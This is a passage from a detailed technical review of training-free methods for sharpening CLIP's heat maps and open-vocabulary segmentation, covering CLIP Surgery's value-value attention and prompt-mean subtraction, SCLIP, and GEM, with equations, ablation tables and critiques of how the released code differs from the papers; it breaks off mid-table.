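Each value-value layer takes its input only from the original path, so the smoothing is not repeated on its own output, and no block receives an input it wasn't trained on. The feed-forward networks of blocks 7 to 12 add nothing directly to $\hat z_i$, but they still affect it through the values of later blocks. For example, the values in block 8 come from $x_i^{(8)}$, which includes the output of block 7's feed-forward network.

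The second path requires an additional attention calculation in six blocks, but it doesn't change CLIP's own score. When Li and colleagues tested how well CLIP's class token recognizes all the labels in an image, they got an average precision of 47.09% with and without the second path.

The released code differs from the description in two ways. It always changes the last six blocks, which are blocks 7 to 12 in ViT-B/16 but blocks 19 to 24 in ViT-L/14. For ResNets, it loads the value weights in place of the query and key weights before computing either output. The class token, which should be unchanged, then also comes from value-value attention, so the ResNet version doesn't preserve CLIP's image embedding. The repository is a demo without the evaluation code, so the published ResNet scores may come from a different implementation.

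Researchers still use the design. *Local-Global Prompt Learning via Sparse Optimal Transport* (2026) takes the global image vector from an unchanged query-key stream and the patch vectors from a parallel value-value stream. In *What's in an Earth Embedding?*, Betti, Ricke and colleagues (2026) use CLIP Surgery's maps to study models that turn geographic coordinates into vectors. They chose CLIP Surgery over Grad-CAM, which tends to highlight the background when applied to CLIP models.

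### Where the gain comes from

Li and colleagues tested the parts on PASCAL Context with ViT-B/16:

| Version | mSC (%) |
|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | −16.73 |
| Value-value attention in the last block only | 29.13 |
| In several blocks, on one path | −7.73 |
| In several blocks, on two paths | 32.30 |
| Two paths, attention outputs only | 34.32 |
| Two paths, feed-forward outputs only | −4.28 |

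Changing the attention in the last block accounts for about 46 of the 51 points between the first row and the best one. When several blocks are changed, adding the second path raises the score by 40 points, but most of that gain recovers what was lost by changing more than the last block. Compared with the much simpler change to the last block alone, the two-path design gains 3.2 points with the feed-forward networks in place and 5.2 with them removed.

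The failure on one path fits Li and colleagues' explanation that later blocks receive unfamiliar inputs. It also fits the explanation in *VL-AcneSeg* that repeated averaging blurs the patches together. The second path removes both problems at once, so the ablation doesn't separate their effects.

Part of the jump from −16.73 only reflects the change of sign. RCLIP, which only reverses the unmodified map, reaches an mSC of 18.21 on PASCAL Context with ViT-B/16 and raises mIoU from 15.76 to 33.25. The changed architecture without the subtraction step reaches an mSC of 31.15 and an mIoU of 43.47. Reversing the map therefore achieves nearly three quarters of the architecture's gain in mSC and more than 60% of its gain in mIoU. The remaining 13 points of mSC and 10 points of mIoU are better evidence that the new attention adds something, because reversing the old map cannot produce them.

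### Five encoders and four datasets

The main results are for the complete method, including the subtraction. On PASCAL Context with ViT-B/16, the subtraction adds 2.8 points of mIoU and 3.2 of mSC, so most of the improvement there comes from the architecture. Each cell gives mIoU, then mSC, in percent.

| Dataset | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
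| ImageNet-S50 | 59.24 / 36.72 | 62.41 / 36.50 | 61.72 / 28.25 | 66.05 / 43.28 | 65.51 / 43.22 |
| VOC 2012 | 51.14 / 41.15 | 55.78 / 41.64 | 54.47 / 34.89 | 53.85 / 44.60 | 52.51 / 44.07 |
| PASCAL Context | 40.10 / 32.90 | 46.28 / 34.32 | 42.71 / 28.11 | 38.50 / 32.44 | 38.03 / 32.21 |
| COCO 2017 | 29.22 / 31.35 | 35.23 / 35.43 | 37.67 / 32.54 | 29.24 / 33.80 | 29.89 / 35.50 |

All twenty contrasts were negative in the unmodified model, and all are now at least 28. Averaged over the encoders, the gain in mSC ranges from 47.7 points on PASCAL Context to 65.2 on VOC 2012.

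The ResNet columns are the most informative because they isolate the attention step, as they did for MaskCLIP, and a single attention layer leaves no choice of blocks. ResNet-50 goes from −27.88 to 44.60 on VOC 2012, the highest contrast on that dataset. Apart from whatever the subtraction adds, this increase comes entirely from value-value attention.

ViT-L/14 has lower contrast than ViT-B/16 on every dataset, but its mIoU is less than four points lower on three of them and is higher on COCO 2017. In Lan and colleagues' rerun, MaskCLIP lost more than half its segmentation score with the larger model, though the tasks differ, so the comparison is loose. A plausible reason is that CLIP Surgery's second path starts from the input to an earlier block and leaves out much of what the original path accumulates later, whereas MaskCLIP adds the full input of the last block.

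Segmentation allows a closer comparison with MaskCLIP, which Li and colleagues reran without its refinements. All the scores are mIoU with ViT-B/16:

| Method | PASCAL Context | COCO-Stuff | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaskCLIP | 22.4 | 15.3 | 22.7 |
| CLIP Surgery | 29.3 | 21.9 | 31.4 |

In the journal version, the changed architecture without the subtraction scores 27.52 on PASCAL Context, about five points above MaskCLIP. Letting similar patches share information therefore seems better than isolating each patch. But the two methods also differ in the number of blocks involved, so the five points can't be attributed to value-value attention alone.

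Li and colleagues also tested the maps as prompts for the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines an object when a user marks points on it. They marked points where the rescaled map exceeded 0.8 as the object and an equal number of the lowest-scoring points as background. The resulting masks scored an mIoU of 5.11 on PASCAL Context with unmodified CLIP and 38.76 with the changed architecture.

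With the complete method at the same threshold and the standard image size of 224 pixels, 79.8% of the points were correct and the masks scored 40.70. Raising the threshold to 0.95 increased the share of correct points to 83.3% but lowered the mask score to 37.65, because SAM had fewer points. Enlarging the images to 512 pixels at the original threshold increased the share of correct points to 84.8% and the mask score to 44.75. The brightest patches are therefore usually on the object.

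### Against Grad-CAM, Bi-Modal and gScoreCAM

Older explanation methods, such as Grad-CAM, work backwards from the image's overall score. Bi-Modal combines gradients with the attention maps of the transformer's layers. gScoreCAM, designed for localizing objects with CLIP, uses gradients to select feature channels, then combines them into a map. All three need a backward pass for each label, whereas CLIP Surgery compares all the labels with the patch outputs of one forward pass.

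Each cell in the table gives mIoU and then mSC on VOC 2012. ECLIP is the trained version of Li and colleagues' 2022 method, with max pooling and new projections.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified patch-text map | 17.78 / −27.88 | 17.36 / −19.86 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.93 / 1.76 | 17.90 / −14.51 |
| Bi-Modal | – | 30.64 / 6.76 |
| gScoreCAM | 48.53 / 33.69 | 11.33 / 1.59 |
| RCLIP | 41.17 / 27.88 | 37.36 / 18.51 |
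| ECLIP | 50.04 / 31.14 | 48.46 / 28.83 |
| CLIP Surgery | 53.85 / 44.60 | 55.78 / 41.64 |

CLIP Surgery wins in both columns, but its lead over gScoreCAM depends heavily on the encoder. The lead is more than 44 points of mIoU with ViT-B/16 and about five with ResNet-50. The ResNet-50 gap is under four points on ImageNet-S50 and PASCAL Context, but it is wider on COCO 2017, where CLIP Surgery scores 29.24 and gScoreCAM scores 12.98.

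Li and colleagues say that gScoreCAM does not suit transformers and performs poorly on fine grids. When the backbone changes from ViT-B/32 (7 × 7 patches) to ViT-B/16 (14 × 14 patches), gScoreCAM's mIoU on VOC 2012 falls by 12 points, while CLIP Surgery's rises by 4.6. They attribute the drop to gScoreCAM highlighting a few patches, which cover less of the object when the patches are smaller.

Bi-Modal has a related weakness, often marking only part of an object. This may be because it uses CLIP's self-attention maps, which are typically extremely sparse according to Zhao et al. in *Gradient-Based Visual Explanation for Transformer-Based CLIP*. With ViT-B/16, the reversed map RCLIP beats Grad-CAM, Bi-Modal and gScoreCAM on all four datasets, so these three methods are weak baselines for CLIP Surgery.

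With ViT-B/16, gScoreCAM has a lower mIoU than the unmodified map, even though gScoreCAM's contrast is positive. Li and colleagues compute mIoU using the threshold that gives the best overlap for each label. At a low threshold, an inverted map can mark nearly the whole image and reach an overlap close to the object's share of the area, while a map that is zero over most of the image cannot. This effect on inverted maps would also explain why unmodified CLIP's mIoU on VOC 2012 hardly varies between encoders.

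These comparisons measure how well the maps locate objects. Li and colleagues also present the maps as explanations of the original CLIP, but better localization can't establish that.

### The case against the feed-forward networks

Li and colleagues left the feed-forward networks out of the second path because of a measurement on VOC 2012. They passed the class token's output from each attention layer and feed-forward network in ViT-B/16 through CLIP's last projection, then computed its cosine similarity with the texts for objects in the image. The attention outputs came closer to the model's final cosine than the feed-forward outputs did. The last feed-forward network's output had a cosine of only 0.1231, below the average cosine between the final image embedding and texts for absent objects. Outputs from the first three feed-forward networks were near that average. Li and colleagues infer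 that these networks push the features towards the wrong labels.

The cosines measure the feed-forward networks' effect on the class token, but the second path removes those networks from the patches. This difference matters a great deal in the last block, because training fitted the final feed-forward network only to the class token. Its effect on patches could be better or worse than its effect on the class token, and the cosines don't show which.

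These cosines don't show that the feed-forward layers harm the class token either. Identifying an object depends on the gap between the right text and the wrong ones. Suppose a feed-forward output has a cosine of 0.12 with "dog" and 0.02 with "cat", while an attention output of the same length has cosines of 0.25 and 0.24. Before normalization, the feed-forward output adds ten times as much to the gap in favor of "dog", even though its cosine with "dog" is lower. Li and colleagues compared each layer's cosine for the right labels with the finished model's cosine for the wrong ones. They would have needed each layer's own cosine for the wrong labels to show that it pushes the class token towards them. Cosines also ignore length, so they can't show how much a layer contributes to the sum.

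The ablation is more direct, but Li and colleagues use the wrong comparison to support their claim that feed-forward outputs spoil the map. They compare attention outputs alone, which score 34.32, with feed-forward outputs alone, which score −4.28. This shows only that feed-forward outputs can't make a good map by themselves. The relevant comparison is between attention outputs alone and both kinds together, which score 32.30, so adding the feed-forward outputs lowers the score by about two points.

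Even those two points are uncertain, because 34.32 is also the score of the complete method with the subtraction step, and the architecture alone scores 31.15 in another table. Leaving out the feed-forward networks raises the score by two points if the row at 32.30 also includes the subtraction, but lowers it by more than one if it doesn't.

Another CLIP Surgery result suggests that most of these feed-forward networks hardly affect the sum. On COCO 2017, moving the start of the second path between block 1 and block 10 changed mSC by only 0.42 points. Starting at block 10 instead of block 1 includes the feed-forward outputs of the first nine blocks in the path's initial vector. If the first three networks did the damage their cosines seemed to imply, starting at block 1 should have been clearly better. Any substantial direct harm would have to come from the last three blocks.

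Switching off a component and measuring the result is the more reliable way to find harmful parts. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) does this with CLIP's attention heads, and searches for those whose removal improves performance on downstream tasks. *Bridge Feature Matching and Cross-Modal Alignment with Mutual-filtering for Zero-shot Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports that, in Lan and colleagues' experiments with ClearCLIP, the residual connection significantly reduced segmentation performance, while the feed-forward network had a negligible effect.

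## CLIP Surgery: subtracting what all prompts share

With value-value attention, the map is brighter on the object than around it, but some bright spots remain in places unrelated to the text. Li and colleagues call these spots noisy activations. To remove these, they subtract from each patch's score the part common to all the prompts. This step, which they call feature surgery, changes the scores but not the image encoder.

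### Spots that appear for every prompt

The spots lie mostly on the background, and the same spots can appear in the maps for several different labels. If CLIP had misclassified a patch as a dog, the patch would light up for "dog" but not for "airplane". Li and colleagues found that the spots appear even when the text is an empty string. They conclude that some features are redundant, meaning that all categories share them.

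A little algebra shows how this can happen. Scale all vectors to length 1, and write each text vector as $\hat F_t=\mu+\delta_t$, where $\mu$ is the average over many texts and $\delta_t$ is what is particular to text $t$. The cosine between patch $i$ and text $t$ is then

$$s_{it}=\hat f_i\cdot\mu+\hat f_i\cdot\delta_t$$

The first term is the same for every text, so a patch where it is large scores highly whatever the prompt. Rescaling makes the problem more visible because it sets the brightest spot to 1, which pushes the object's values down.

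The empty-string result shows that the spots don't depend on a particular word, but it doesn't explain why these patches have a large shared term and others don't. Another account traces such spots to a few patches with abnormally large activations.

### The equations

Li and colleagues begin by multiplying the patch vector and the text vector channel by channel. For patch $i$, prompt $t$ and channel $c$, the product is

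$$g_{itc}=\hat f_{ic}\,\hat F_{tc}$$

Adding these products over the channels would give the ordinary cosine $s_{it}$.

Next, they give each of the $N$ prompts a weight that depends on how well it matches the whole image. The weight comes from a softmax over CLIP's own image-level scores, divided by its mean:

$$p_t=\frac{e^{2S(I,T_t)}}{\sum_k e^{2S(I,T_k)}},\qquad w_t=\frac{p_t}{\frac1N\sum_k p_k}$$

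The weighted mean over the prompts is the redundant feature. They subtract it from every product and add up the channels:

$$r_{ic}=\frac1N\sum_k w_k\,g_{ikc},\qquad \tilde s_{it}=\sum_c\left(g_{itc}-r_{ic}\right)$$

The channels enter only through a sum, so it makes no difference whether one adds them up at the end or at the beginning. Doing it at the beginning gives

$$\tilde s_{it}=s_{it}-\frac1N\sum_k w_k\,s_{ik}$$

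The weights average to 1, so the whole procedure subtracts from each patch its weighted mean cosine over all the prompts. The channel-by-channel products are unnecessary. For 196 patches, 59 prompts and the 512 channels of ViT-B/16, there are about 5.9 million of them, while the formula above uses only 11,564 cosines.

According to a comment in xmed-lab's code, the weights are meant to restrain the influence of obvious classes on others. If the image clearly shows a dog, "dog" gets a larger weight, and the maps for the other words lose more of the dog's pattern. The effect is mild because the factor of 2 in the exponent is small. If two prompts differ by 0.1 in their cosine with the image, one weight is only 1.22 times the other. When Li and colleagues varied the factor between 1 and 10 on COCO 2017 with ViT-B/16, mSC changed by just 0.12 points.

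### An example with two patches

This example uses invented numbers and equal weights. One patch shows part of a dog, and the other is a noisy background patch.

| | "dog" | "cat" | "grass" | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object patch, before | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Noisy patch, before | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Object patch, after | 0.04 | 0 | −0.04 | 0 |
| Noisy patch, after | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

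Before the subtraction, the noisy patch scores higher for "dog" than the object patch, at 0.27 against 0.26. Afterwards, the noisy patch scores 0 and the object patch scores 0.04.

In the map for "grass", however, the noisy patch is still brighter than the other one, because its score of 0 is higher than −0.04. This does no harm if the image contains grass, since a patch of real grass should score above 0. If the image contains no grass, the noisy patch may well be the brightest one, and rescaling will raise its score to 1. The subtraction is therefore less dependable for words that describe nothing in the image.

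The released function doesn't quite follow the published formula. xmed-lab multiplies each prompt's products by its weight before the subtraction, so the code computes

$$\tilde s^{\,\text{code}}_{it}=w_t\,s_{it}-\frac1N\sum_k w_k\,s_{ik}$$

Suppose the whole image has cosines of 0.26, 0.22 and 0.18 with the three words. The weights are then 1.08, 1.00 and 0.92. Under the published formula, the noisy patch still scores exactly 0 for "dog" and the object patch scores 0.038. Under the code, the two patches score 0.022 and 0.059, so the noisy spot becomes dimmer but doesn't disappear. As with the ResNet code, it is unclear which version produced the published scores.

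### The winning class stays the same

The subtracted mean differs from patch to patch, but at any one patch it is the same for every word, so the word with the highest cosine similarity before the subtraction still has the highest score after it. The step therefore does not help segmentation, which only uses the highest-scoring class at each patch. Li and colleagues say this and leave the step out of their segmentation experiments. If they used the published formula, something other than the subtraction must explain the gap between their segmentation scores for the new architecture alone and for CLIP Surgery.

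The code can change which prompt scores highest for a patch. With the weights above, a patch with a cosine of 0.20 for "dog" and 0.22 for "grass" is labeled "dog", because the weighted values are 0.216 and 0.203.

The subtraction changes how the patches rank within the map for one word, and this ranking determines what the heat map looks like.

### A single prompt cancels itself

If the user supplies only one text, its weight is 1 and the mean over all prompts is that text's own cosine. Every patch then scores 0 and there is no map. For this case Li and colleagues subtract the cosine with an empty string instead:

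$$\tilde s_i=\hat f_i\cdot\left(\hat F_T-\hat F_{\text{empty}}\right)$$

The CLIP Surgery paper describes the empty string as just the start and end markers of a text. The xmed-lab demo, however, passes the empty string to the same function that puts class names into the prompt templates, so the vector it subtracts probably comes from phrases like "a photo of a" with nothing after them. Such phrases may be a better reference, because the text vector for "dog" comes from the same templates, and the subtraction also removes what the template contributes.

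Li and colleagues used the empty-string version in their experiment with the Segment Anything Model, where each image got a single text. They also used it to draw maps for whole captions, which likewise have no list of rival categories.

The demo also combines two targets, "person" and "bench", by splitting them into separate texts and subtracting the empty string from each. The version with the mean over prompts would have worked badly here. With two prompts and equal weights, the formula reduces to

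$$\tilde s_{i,\text{person}}=\tfrac12\left(s_{i,\text{person}}-s_{i,\text{bench}}\right)$$

and the score for "bench" is the same number with the opposite sign. After rescaling, one map is the exact negative of the other, so a patch of sky that is dark in one has to be bright in the other.

### The map for one word depends on the other words

Under the same formula, the map for "dog" depends on which other prompts the user supplies. In the next example, again with invented numbers and equal weights, a dog stands in tall grass. One patch shows its head and another its legs. The last two columns give the score for "dog" when the only other prompt is "cat" and when it is "grass".

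| | Cosine, "dog" | Cosine, "cat" | Cosine, "grass" | "dog" score, beside "cat" | "dog" score, beside "grass" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Legs | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Changing the other prompt from "cat" to "grass" moves the brighter patch in the "dog" map from the legs to the head, even though the image, the model and the word "dog" stay the same.

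A long list makes the map less sensitive to any single word. Adding a word whose cosine is 0.1 above the mean shifts the subtracted term by 0.033 if the list had two words, but by less than 0.002 if it had 59. The map still depends on the overall mix of words in the list. The demo from xmed-lab draws maps for four words, "bench", "person", "ground" and "building", and uses 55 more only for the subtraction. Those 55 include "floor", "grass", "road", "sidewalk", "track" and "platform", which all probably resemble "ground", so much of what makes a patch look like ground goes into the subtracted mean. Leaving those six words out would change the map for "ground".

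Subtraction works worst when the prompts are near-synonyms. With "dog" and "puppy" as the only prompts, the map shows where one word fits slightly better than the other, and rescaling stretches that small difference over the full range. *The Solution for the 5th GCAIAC Zero-shot Referring Expression Comprehension Challenge* (2024), an entry in a contest to find the object that a phrase describes, similarly criticizes RedCircle, an earlier method that subtracts a large set of negative texts, because negatives close in meaning to the target can make results worse and the effect is hard to control. The contest entry instead deletes filler such as "a photo of" from the prompt.

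CLIP's score for an image and the text "dog" doesn't depend on any other text, so a map that changes with the other prompts can't be an explanation of that score alone. At best it explains why the image matches "dog" better than the rest of the list, which is often what a user wants to know. A reader who sees only the map can't tell whether the dog's legs are dark because they match "dog" poorly or because they match "grass" well, so they also need the list of prompts. The empty-string version avoids this problem, but it makes one particular reference the standard for every map.

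### The measured effect

Li and colleagues used PASCAL Context and ViT-B/16 to measure what each part of CLIP Surgery adds. The last column shows mean average precision (mAP) for multi-label recognition, the task of finding all the labels that apply to an image. All values are percentages.

| Version | mSC | mIoU | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | −16.73 | 15.76 | 47.09 |
| New attention on a second path | 31.15 | 43.47 | 47.09 |
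| The same, with the subtraction | 34.32 | 46.28 | 52.61 |

The subtraction adds only about three points to each of the two map measures. Spots cover only a few patches, so removing all of them might not change an average over the whole image by much. The gain also need not come from removing spots. When mSC is computed for a map of "person", a horse in the picture counts as background. Subtracting the mean over a list that includes "horse" should make the horse darker, which raises the score even in an image without spots.

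For multi-label recognition, the class token's output takes the place of the patch outputs, and the formula subtracts from each label's score the image's weighted mean over all labels. The order of the labels within an image stays the same. But average precision ranks all the images for one label, and there the subtraction does have an effect: an image that has high cosines with every text no longer comes near the top for every label. Li and colleagues also tested this on NUS-Wide, a dataset of web photographs with several labels each:

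| Model on NUS-Wide | mAP without the subtraction | mAP with it |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 35.58 | 47.19 |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 32.75 | 39.99 |
| TaI-DPT, ResNet-50 | 46.99 | 48.55 |

TaI-DPT, a version of CLIP with prompts tuned for this task, leaves much less room for improvement. An earlier version of the paper reported an improvement of only 4.41 points on NUS-Wide, so the 11.61 points for ViT-B/16 may depend a lot on the details of the evaluation.

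One such detail is the softmax that normally turns CLIP's cosines into probabilities. Li and colleagues write that the subtraction replaces it, which implies that their baseline still had it. A softmax raises one label's probability only by lowering the others', which is wrong when several labels apply. Suppose a photograph of a person walking a dog has cosines of 0.28 for "person", 0.26 for "dog" and 0.15 for "car", while a blurred photograph with no dog has 0.20, 0.22 and 0.18. If the softmax multiplies cosines by 100, roughly the scale CLIP learns in training, "dog" gets a probability of 12% in the first image and 87% in the second. The subtraction ranks the two images correctly for "dog", with scores of 0.03 and 0.02, but so do the plain cosines, 0.26 and 0.22. Some of the gain in mAP may therefore come from dropping the softmax, and measuring how much would require a baseline of plain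 cosines.

### Subtracting the north pole

Betti and colleagues faced a version of the single-prompt problem when they used CLIP Surgery to study models that turn coordinates into vectors. Their maps use a location's vector in place of the text vector. Each image has only one location, so subtracting the mean over prompts would cancel that vector. Coordinates also have no equivalent of the empty string, because every pair is a valid place.

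They chose the north pole as a substitute. If $\hat F_\ell$ is the vector for the image's location and $\hat F_n$ the vector for latitude 90 and longitude 0, the score of each patch is

$$\tilde s_i=\hat f_i\cdot\left(\hat F_\ell-\hat F_n\right)$$

Betti and colleagues reason that most location models were trained on few or no images from there, so the vector should carry little information about any real place. They call this a heuristic. A model's output for a place missing from its training data isn't necessarily neutral, though. It could resemble the output for Greenland, and subtracting it would then remove ice and snow from the maps. Averaging the vectors of many locations would be closer to the original method, and their description of the formula allows a mean over classes instead of a null vector.

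For photographs from Florence, Paris, Seoul and Peru, they found noticeably fewer confusing highlights on the background with CLIP Surgery than without it. Because they switched on the new attention and the subtraction together, the comparison doesn't show whether the north pole helps. Even with both changes, the maps remained hard to interpret on satellite images of deserts, which look much the same everywhere.

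## SCLIP, GEM and NACLIP: letting similar or nearby patches attend to each other

CLIP Surgery compares patches by their values. Three methods from 2023 and 2024 differ in which vectors they compare and in whether similarity alone decides which patches share information. SCLIP compares queries with queries and keys with keys, GEM uses queries, keys and values, and NACLIP also favours patches that are close together in the image. SCLIP, GEM and NACLIP all attribute CLIP's poor localization to query-key attention in the last block.

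### SCLIP: query-query and key-key attention

Wang, Mei and Yuille (2023) began *SCLIP* by examining CLIP's segmentation mistakes. In a photograph of flamingos, the unmodified model labelled the birds "water" and the water "flamingo". They took this to mean that the patch outputs have the right content in the wrong positions, and suspected attention because it is the step that moves information between patches.

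Wang and colleagues plotted the attention in CLIP's last block and found that patches in different parts of an image attend to much the same places, which roughly trace the main object. They call the resulting features spatial-invariant. Such features suit describing a whole image with one vector, but segmentation needs each patch's output to reflect its own position.

This diagnosis doesn't fully explain an inverted map. If all patches had the same attention weights, $o_i$ would be the same for every patch, and their outputs would differ only because of $x_i$, which the residual connection carries past the attention step. The map would lose contrast, but the identical weights wouldn't make the grass brighter than the dog. That difference would have to come from $x_i$ or the feed-forward network.

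SCLIP replaces the attention weights of the last block with the sum of two softmaxes:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot q_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_m\exp(q_i\cdot q_m/\sqrt d)}+\frac{\exp(k_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_m\exp(k_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt d)}$$

A patch now attends to patches whose query or key resembles its own. The values, the residual connection and the feed-forward network are unchanged. Wang and colleagues see the projection as just a way to measure distance, so they expected the choice of matrix to matter little. In their tests, even random matrices scored only a few points lower.

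Each patch's weights add up to 2 instead of 1. The attention output is therefore twice as long as it would be if the two softmaxes were averaged, so it has more influence when the residual connection adds it to $x_i$. Wang and colleagues don't discuss this factor of 2.

SCLIP raised CLIP's average mIoU over eight segmentation benchmarks from 14.1 to 38.2. MaskCLIP reached 30.3 in the same comparison, so isolating each patch gives about two thirds of the gain, and letting similar patches share information adds the remaining 7.9 points. TCL, a model that learned segmentation from images and captions, scored 33.9.

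Another test by Wang and colleagues supports the view that query-key attention selects the wrong patches, not just too many. They sharpened the original weights by dividing the dot products by smaller numbers, so that each patch concentrated on its best matches. In the limit, where each patch attends only to its best match, the score on VOC21 fell from 18.8 to 14.8.

### GEM: normalized attention with all three projections

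To explain why CLIP Surgery works, Bousselham and colleagues treat value-value attention as one case of self-self attention, in which a block compares any one projection with itself. Their method, GEM (Grounding Everything Module), keeps CLIP Surgery's second path but starts it later, so it covers only the last four blocks (9 to 12 in ViT-B/16).

Let $r_i$ stand for the query, key or value of patch $i$. GEM first divides it by its length:

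$$p_i=\frac{r_i}{\lVert r_i\rVert}$$

Normalizing the vectors stops patches with unusually long ones from dominating the others, which can happen in CLIP Surgery. But the usual scaling no longer works, because it would make the attention weights nearly equal. The dot product of two normalized vectors is at most 1, and an attention head with 64 channels would divide it by 8. If one of 196 patches had a similarity of 1 and the rest had 0, the matching patch would get 0.58% of the weight and each of the others 0.51%.

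GEM therefore divides by a temperature that it computes from the image:

$$\tau=\frac{\sqrt d}{\frac1n\sum_i\lVert x_i\rVert}$$

Here $d$ is the token dimension and $n$ is the number of tokens. If the tokens are on average ten times as long as $\sqrt d$, then $\tau=0.1$ and the matching patch in the example gets 99% of the weight. Bousselham and colleagues describe the temperature as a product involving the average token length, but their formula divides by that length. They tried multiples of $\tau$ on PASCAL VOC and PASCAL Context, and the value from the formula worked best on both.

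Before using the vectors to average anything else, GEM averages them with one another and normalizes the result again:

$$\tilde p_i=\sum_j\frac{\exp(p_i\cdot p_j/\tau)}{\sum_m\exp(p_i\cdot p_m/\tau)}\,p_j,\qquad p'_i=\frac{\tilde p_i}{\lVert\tilde p_i\rVert}$$

Each vector moves towards the vectors it resembles. The new vectors then set the weights for averaging the values:

$$o^{(r)}_i=\sum_j\frac{\exp(p'_i\cdot p'_j/\tau)}{\sum_m\exp(p'_i\cdot p'_m/\tau)}\,v_j$$

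GEM does this separately for queries, keys and values, and takes the mean:

$$o_i=\tfrac13\left(o^{(q)}_i+o^{(k)}_i+o^{(v)}_i\right)$$

The preprint by Bousselham and colleagues divides by 2 instead of 3. This affects the result because the second path adds this output to the patch's existing representation.

The table compares the training-free methods they evaluated using ViT-B/16. The first three columns give mIoU, and the last gives the overlap on annotated points in OpenImages, a large collection of photographs.

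| Method | PASCAL VOC | PASCAL Context | ADE20K | OpenImages points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | 10.4 | 7.7 | 1.7 | 27.6 |
| MaskCLIP | 28.6 | 23.8 | 10.2 | 42.0 |
| CLIP Surgery | 41.2 | 30.5 | 12.9 | 47.8 |
| GEM | 46.2 | 32.6 | 15.7 | 50.9 |

GEM's scores for PASCAL VOC and PASCAL Context seem to come from different versions. Bousselham and colleagues write that they used one round of averaging throughout. But in their test of the number of rounds, the VOC score of 46.2 comes from two rounds, while the Context score of 32.6 comes from one. One round gives 45.5 on VOC, so GEM's lead over CLIP Surgery on that dataset is probably 4.3 points with the stated settings, rather than 5.

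The OpenImages test is closer than segmentation to how people use heat maps. Its 36,702 images have 5,827 different labels, and annotators marked points on and off each labelled object. Bousselham and colleagues made a separate map for each label known to be in the image, rescaled it to run from 0 to 1, and counted points above 0.5 as part of the object. The maps aren't compared with one another, so a map that is brighter on the background than on the object scores badly. GroupViT, the best of three trained segmentation models they tested, reached 36.5, well below MaskCLIP.

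GEM's maps still go wrong when a phrase contains a misleading word. With the text "Human body", the map covers both a person and the body of a car. With "Vehicle registration plate", it covers the whole car as well as the plate, and changing the text to "License plate" reduces the problem. Bousselham and colleagues attribute these errors to the text encoder, which changing the image encoder can't correct.

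### Which vectors to compare

Bousselham and colleagues conclude that any of the three projections works. *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* (Zohra, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also allows a comparison of the projections, without GEM's second path. The paper studies replacements for the softmax, but its baseline scores use the ordinary softmax. For these baselines, Zohra, Zhao and colleagues changed the attention weights only in the last block and kept the residual connection and feed-forward network. The table gives both sets of results on PASCAL VOC, in mIoU. "Normalized" means that Bousselham and colleagues also divided the vectors by their lengths and used the adaptive temperature.

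| Attention weights | Second path, ViT-B/16 | Second path, normalized, ViT-B/16 | Last block only, ViT-B/16 | Last block only, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query-key (unmodified CLIP) | 10.4 | – | 13.35 | 6.48 |
| Value-value | 41.9 | 44.4 | 45.27 | 24.55 |
| Key-key | 43.9 | 44.8 | 21.33 | 5.02 |
| Query-query | 43.8 | 44.7 | 33.21 | 6.11 |
| All three | 43.1 | 45.1 | 40.25 | 8.74 |

On the second path, the choice of projection changes the score by at most two points. In the last block of ViT-B/16, the choice changes the score by 24 points. With ViT-L/14, key-key and query-query attention do worse than the attention they replace. So the claim that any projection works holds for GEM's architecture but not for self-self attention in general.

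Combining the projections helps only a little. Without normalization, the ensemble scores lower than key-key or query-query attention alone, and with normalization it scores 0.3 points higher than the best single projection. Its main advantage is that the user doesn't have to choose a projection.

Zohra and colleagues trace the differences between projections to how much weight a patch gives to patches of other classes. In ViT-B/16, value-value attention already concentrates on the right patches, while query-query and key-key attention give small weights to many irrelevant ones. When they replaced the softmax with entmax, which sets the lowest weights to exactly zero, the score for query-query attention rose from 33.21 to 42.58. The score for value-value attention fell from 45.27 to 42.52, presumably because entmax had little to remove except useful patches. The many small weights therefore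 seem to account for much of the difference between projections.

The results for SCLIP are hard to reconcile with these. Wang and colleagues report 58.4 on VOC for key-key attention alone in the last block, while Zohra and colleagues report 21.33. The evaluations differ in several ways, including their image windows and background detection. Zohra and colleagues also average query-query and key-key attention, while SCLIP adds them. This factor of two may also contribute to the gap between their score of 27.68 and SCLIP's 59.1, but neither paper tests its effect separately.

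The SCLIP and GEM papers cover only transformers. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) reports that self-self attention performs poorly for segmentation with CLIP's ResNet version. But CLIP Surgery greatly improved heat maps on ResNets, so the benefit for ResNets may depend on the task or the implementation.

### Self-self attention as clustering

Bousselham and colleagues explain self-self attention as clustering. Averaging over similar patches moves them towards a common mean, and repeating the step pulls them closer together. This is similar to mean-shift clustering, an older algorithm in which points repeatedly move towards the average of the points around them.

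To illustrate this, they passed 20 random five-dimensional vectors through a random projection, then applied normalized self-self attention for 3, 10 and 30 rounds at four temperatures from 0.07 to 0.18. The vectors gathered into clusters, and more rounds or a higher temperature produced fewer, larger clusters.

In the simulation, self-self attention forms clusters even though random vectors have no real groups. It will group patches whether or not they belong together, so its usefulness depends on CLIP's vectors already being more similar within an object than between objects. The tests with different numbers of rounds are consistent with this. VOC, which has few classes per image, does best with two rounds, while PASCAL Context, which has more, does best with one. The larger clusters from a second round are more likely to merge different things when an image has more classes.

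Bousselham and colleagues tested the account more directly by replacing self-self attention with K-means, a standard clustering algorithm that assigns every patch to one of $K$ groups. They ran it both on all attention heads together and on each head separately, trying five values of $K$. The table gives the best score over those values for each dataset.

| Grouping method | PASCAL VOC | PASCAL Context | ADE20K | OpenImages points |
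|---|---|---|---|---|
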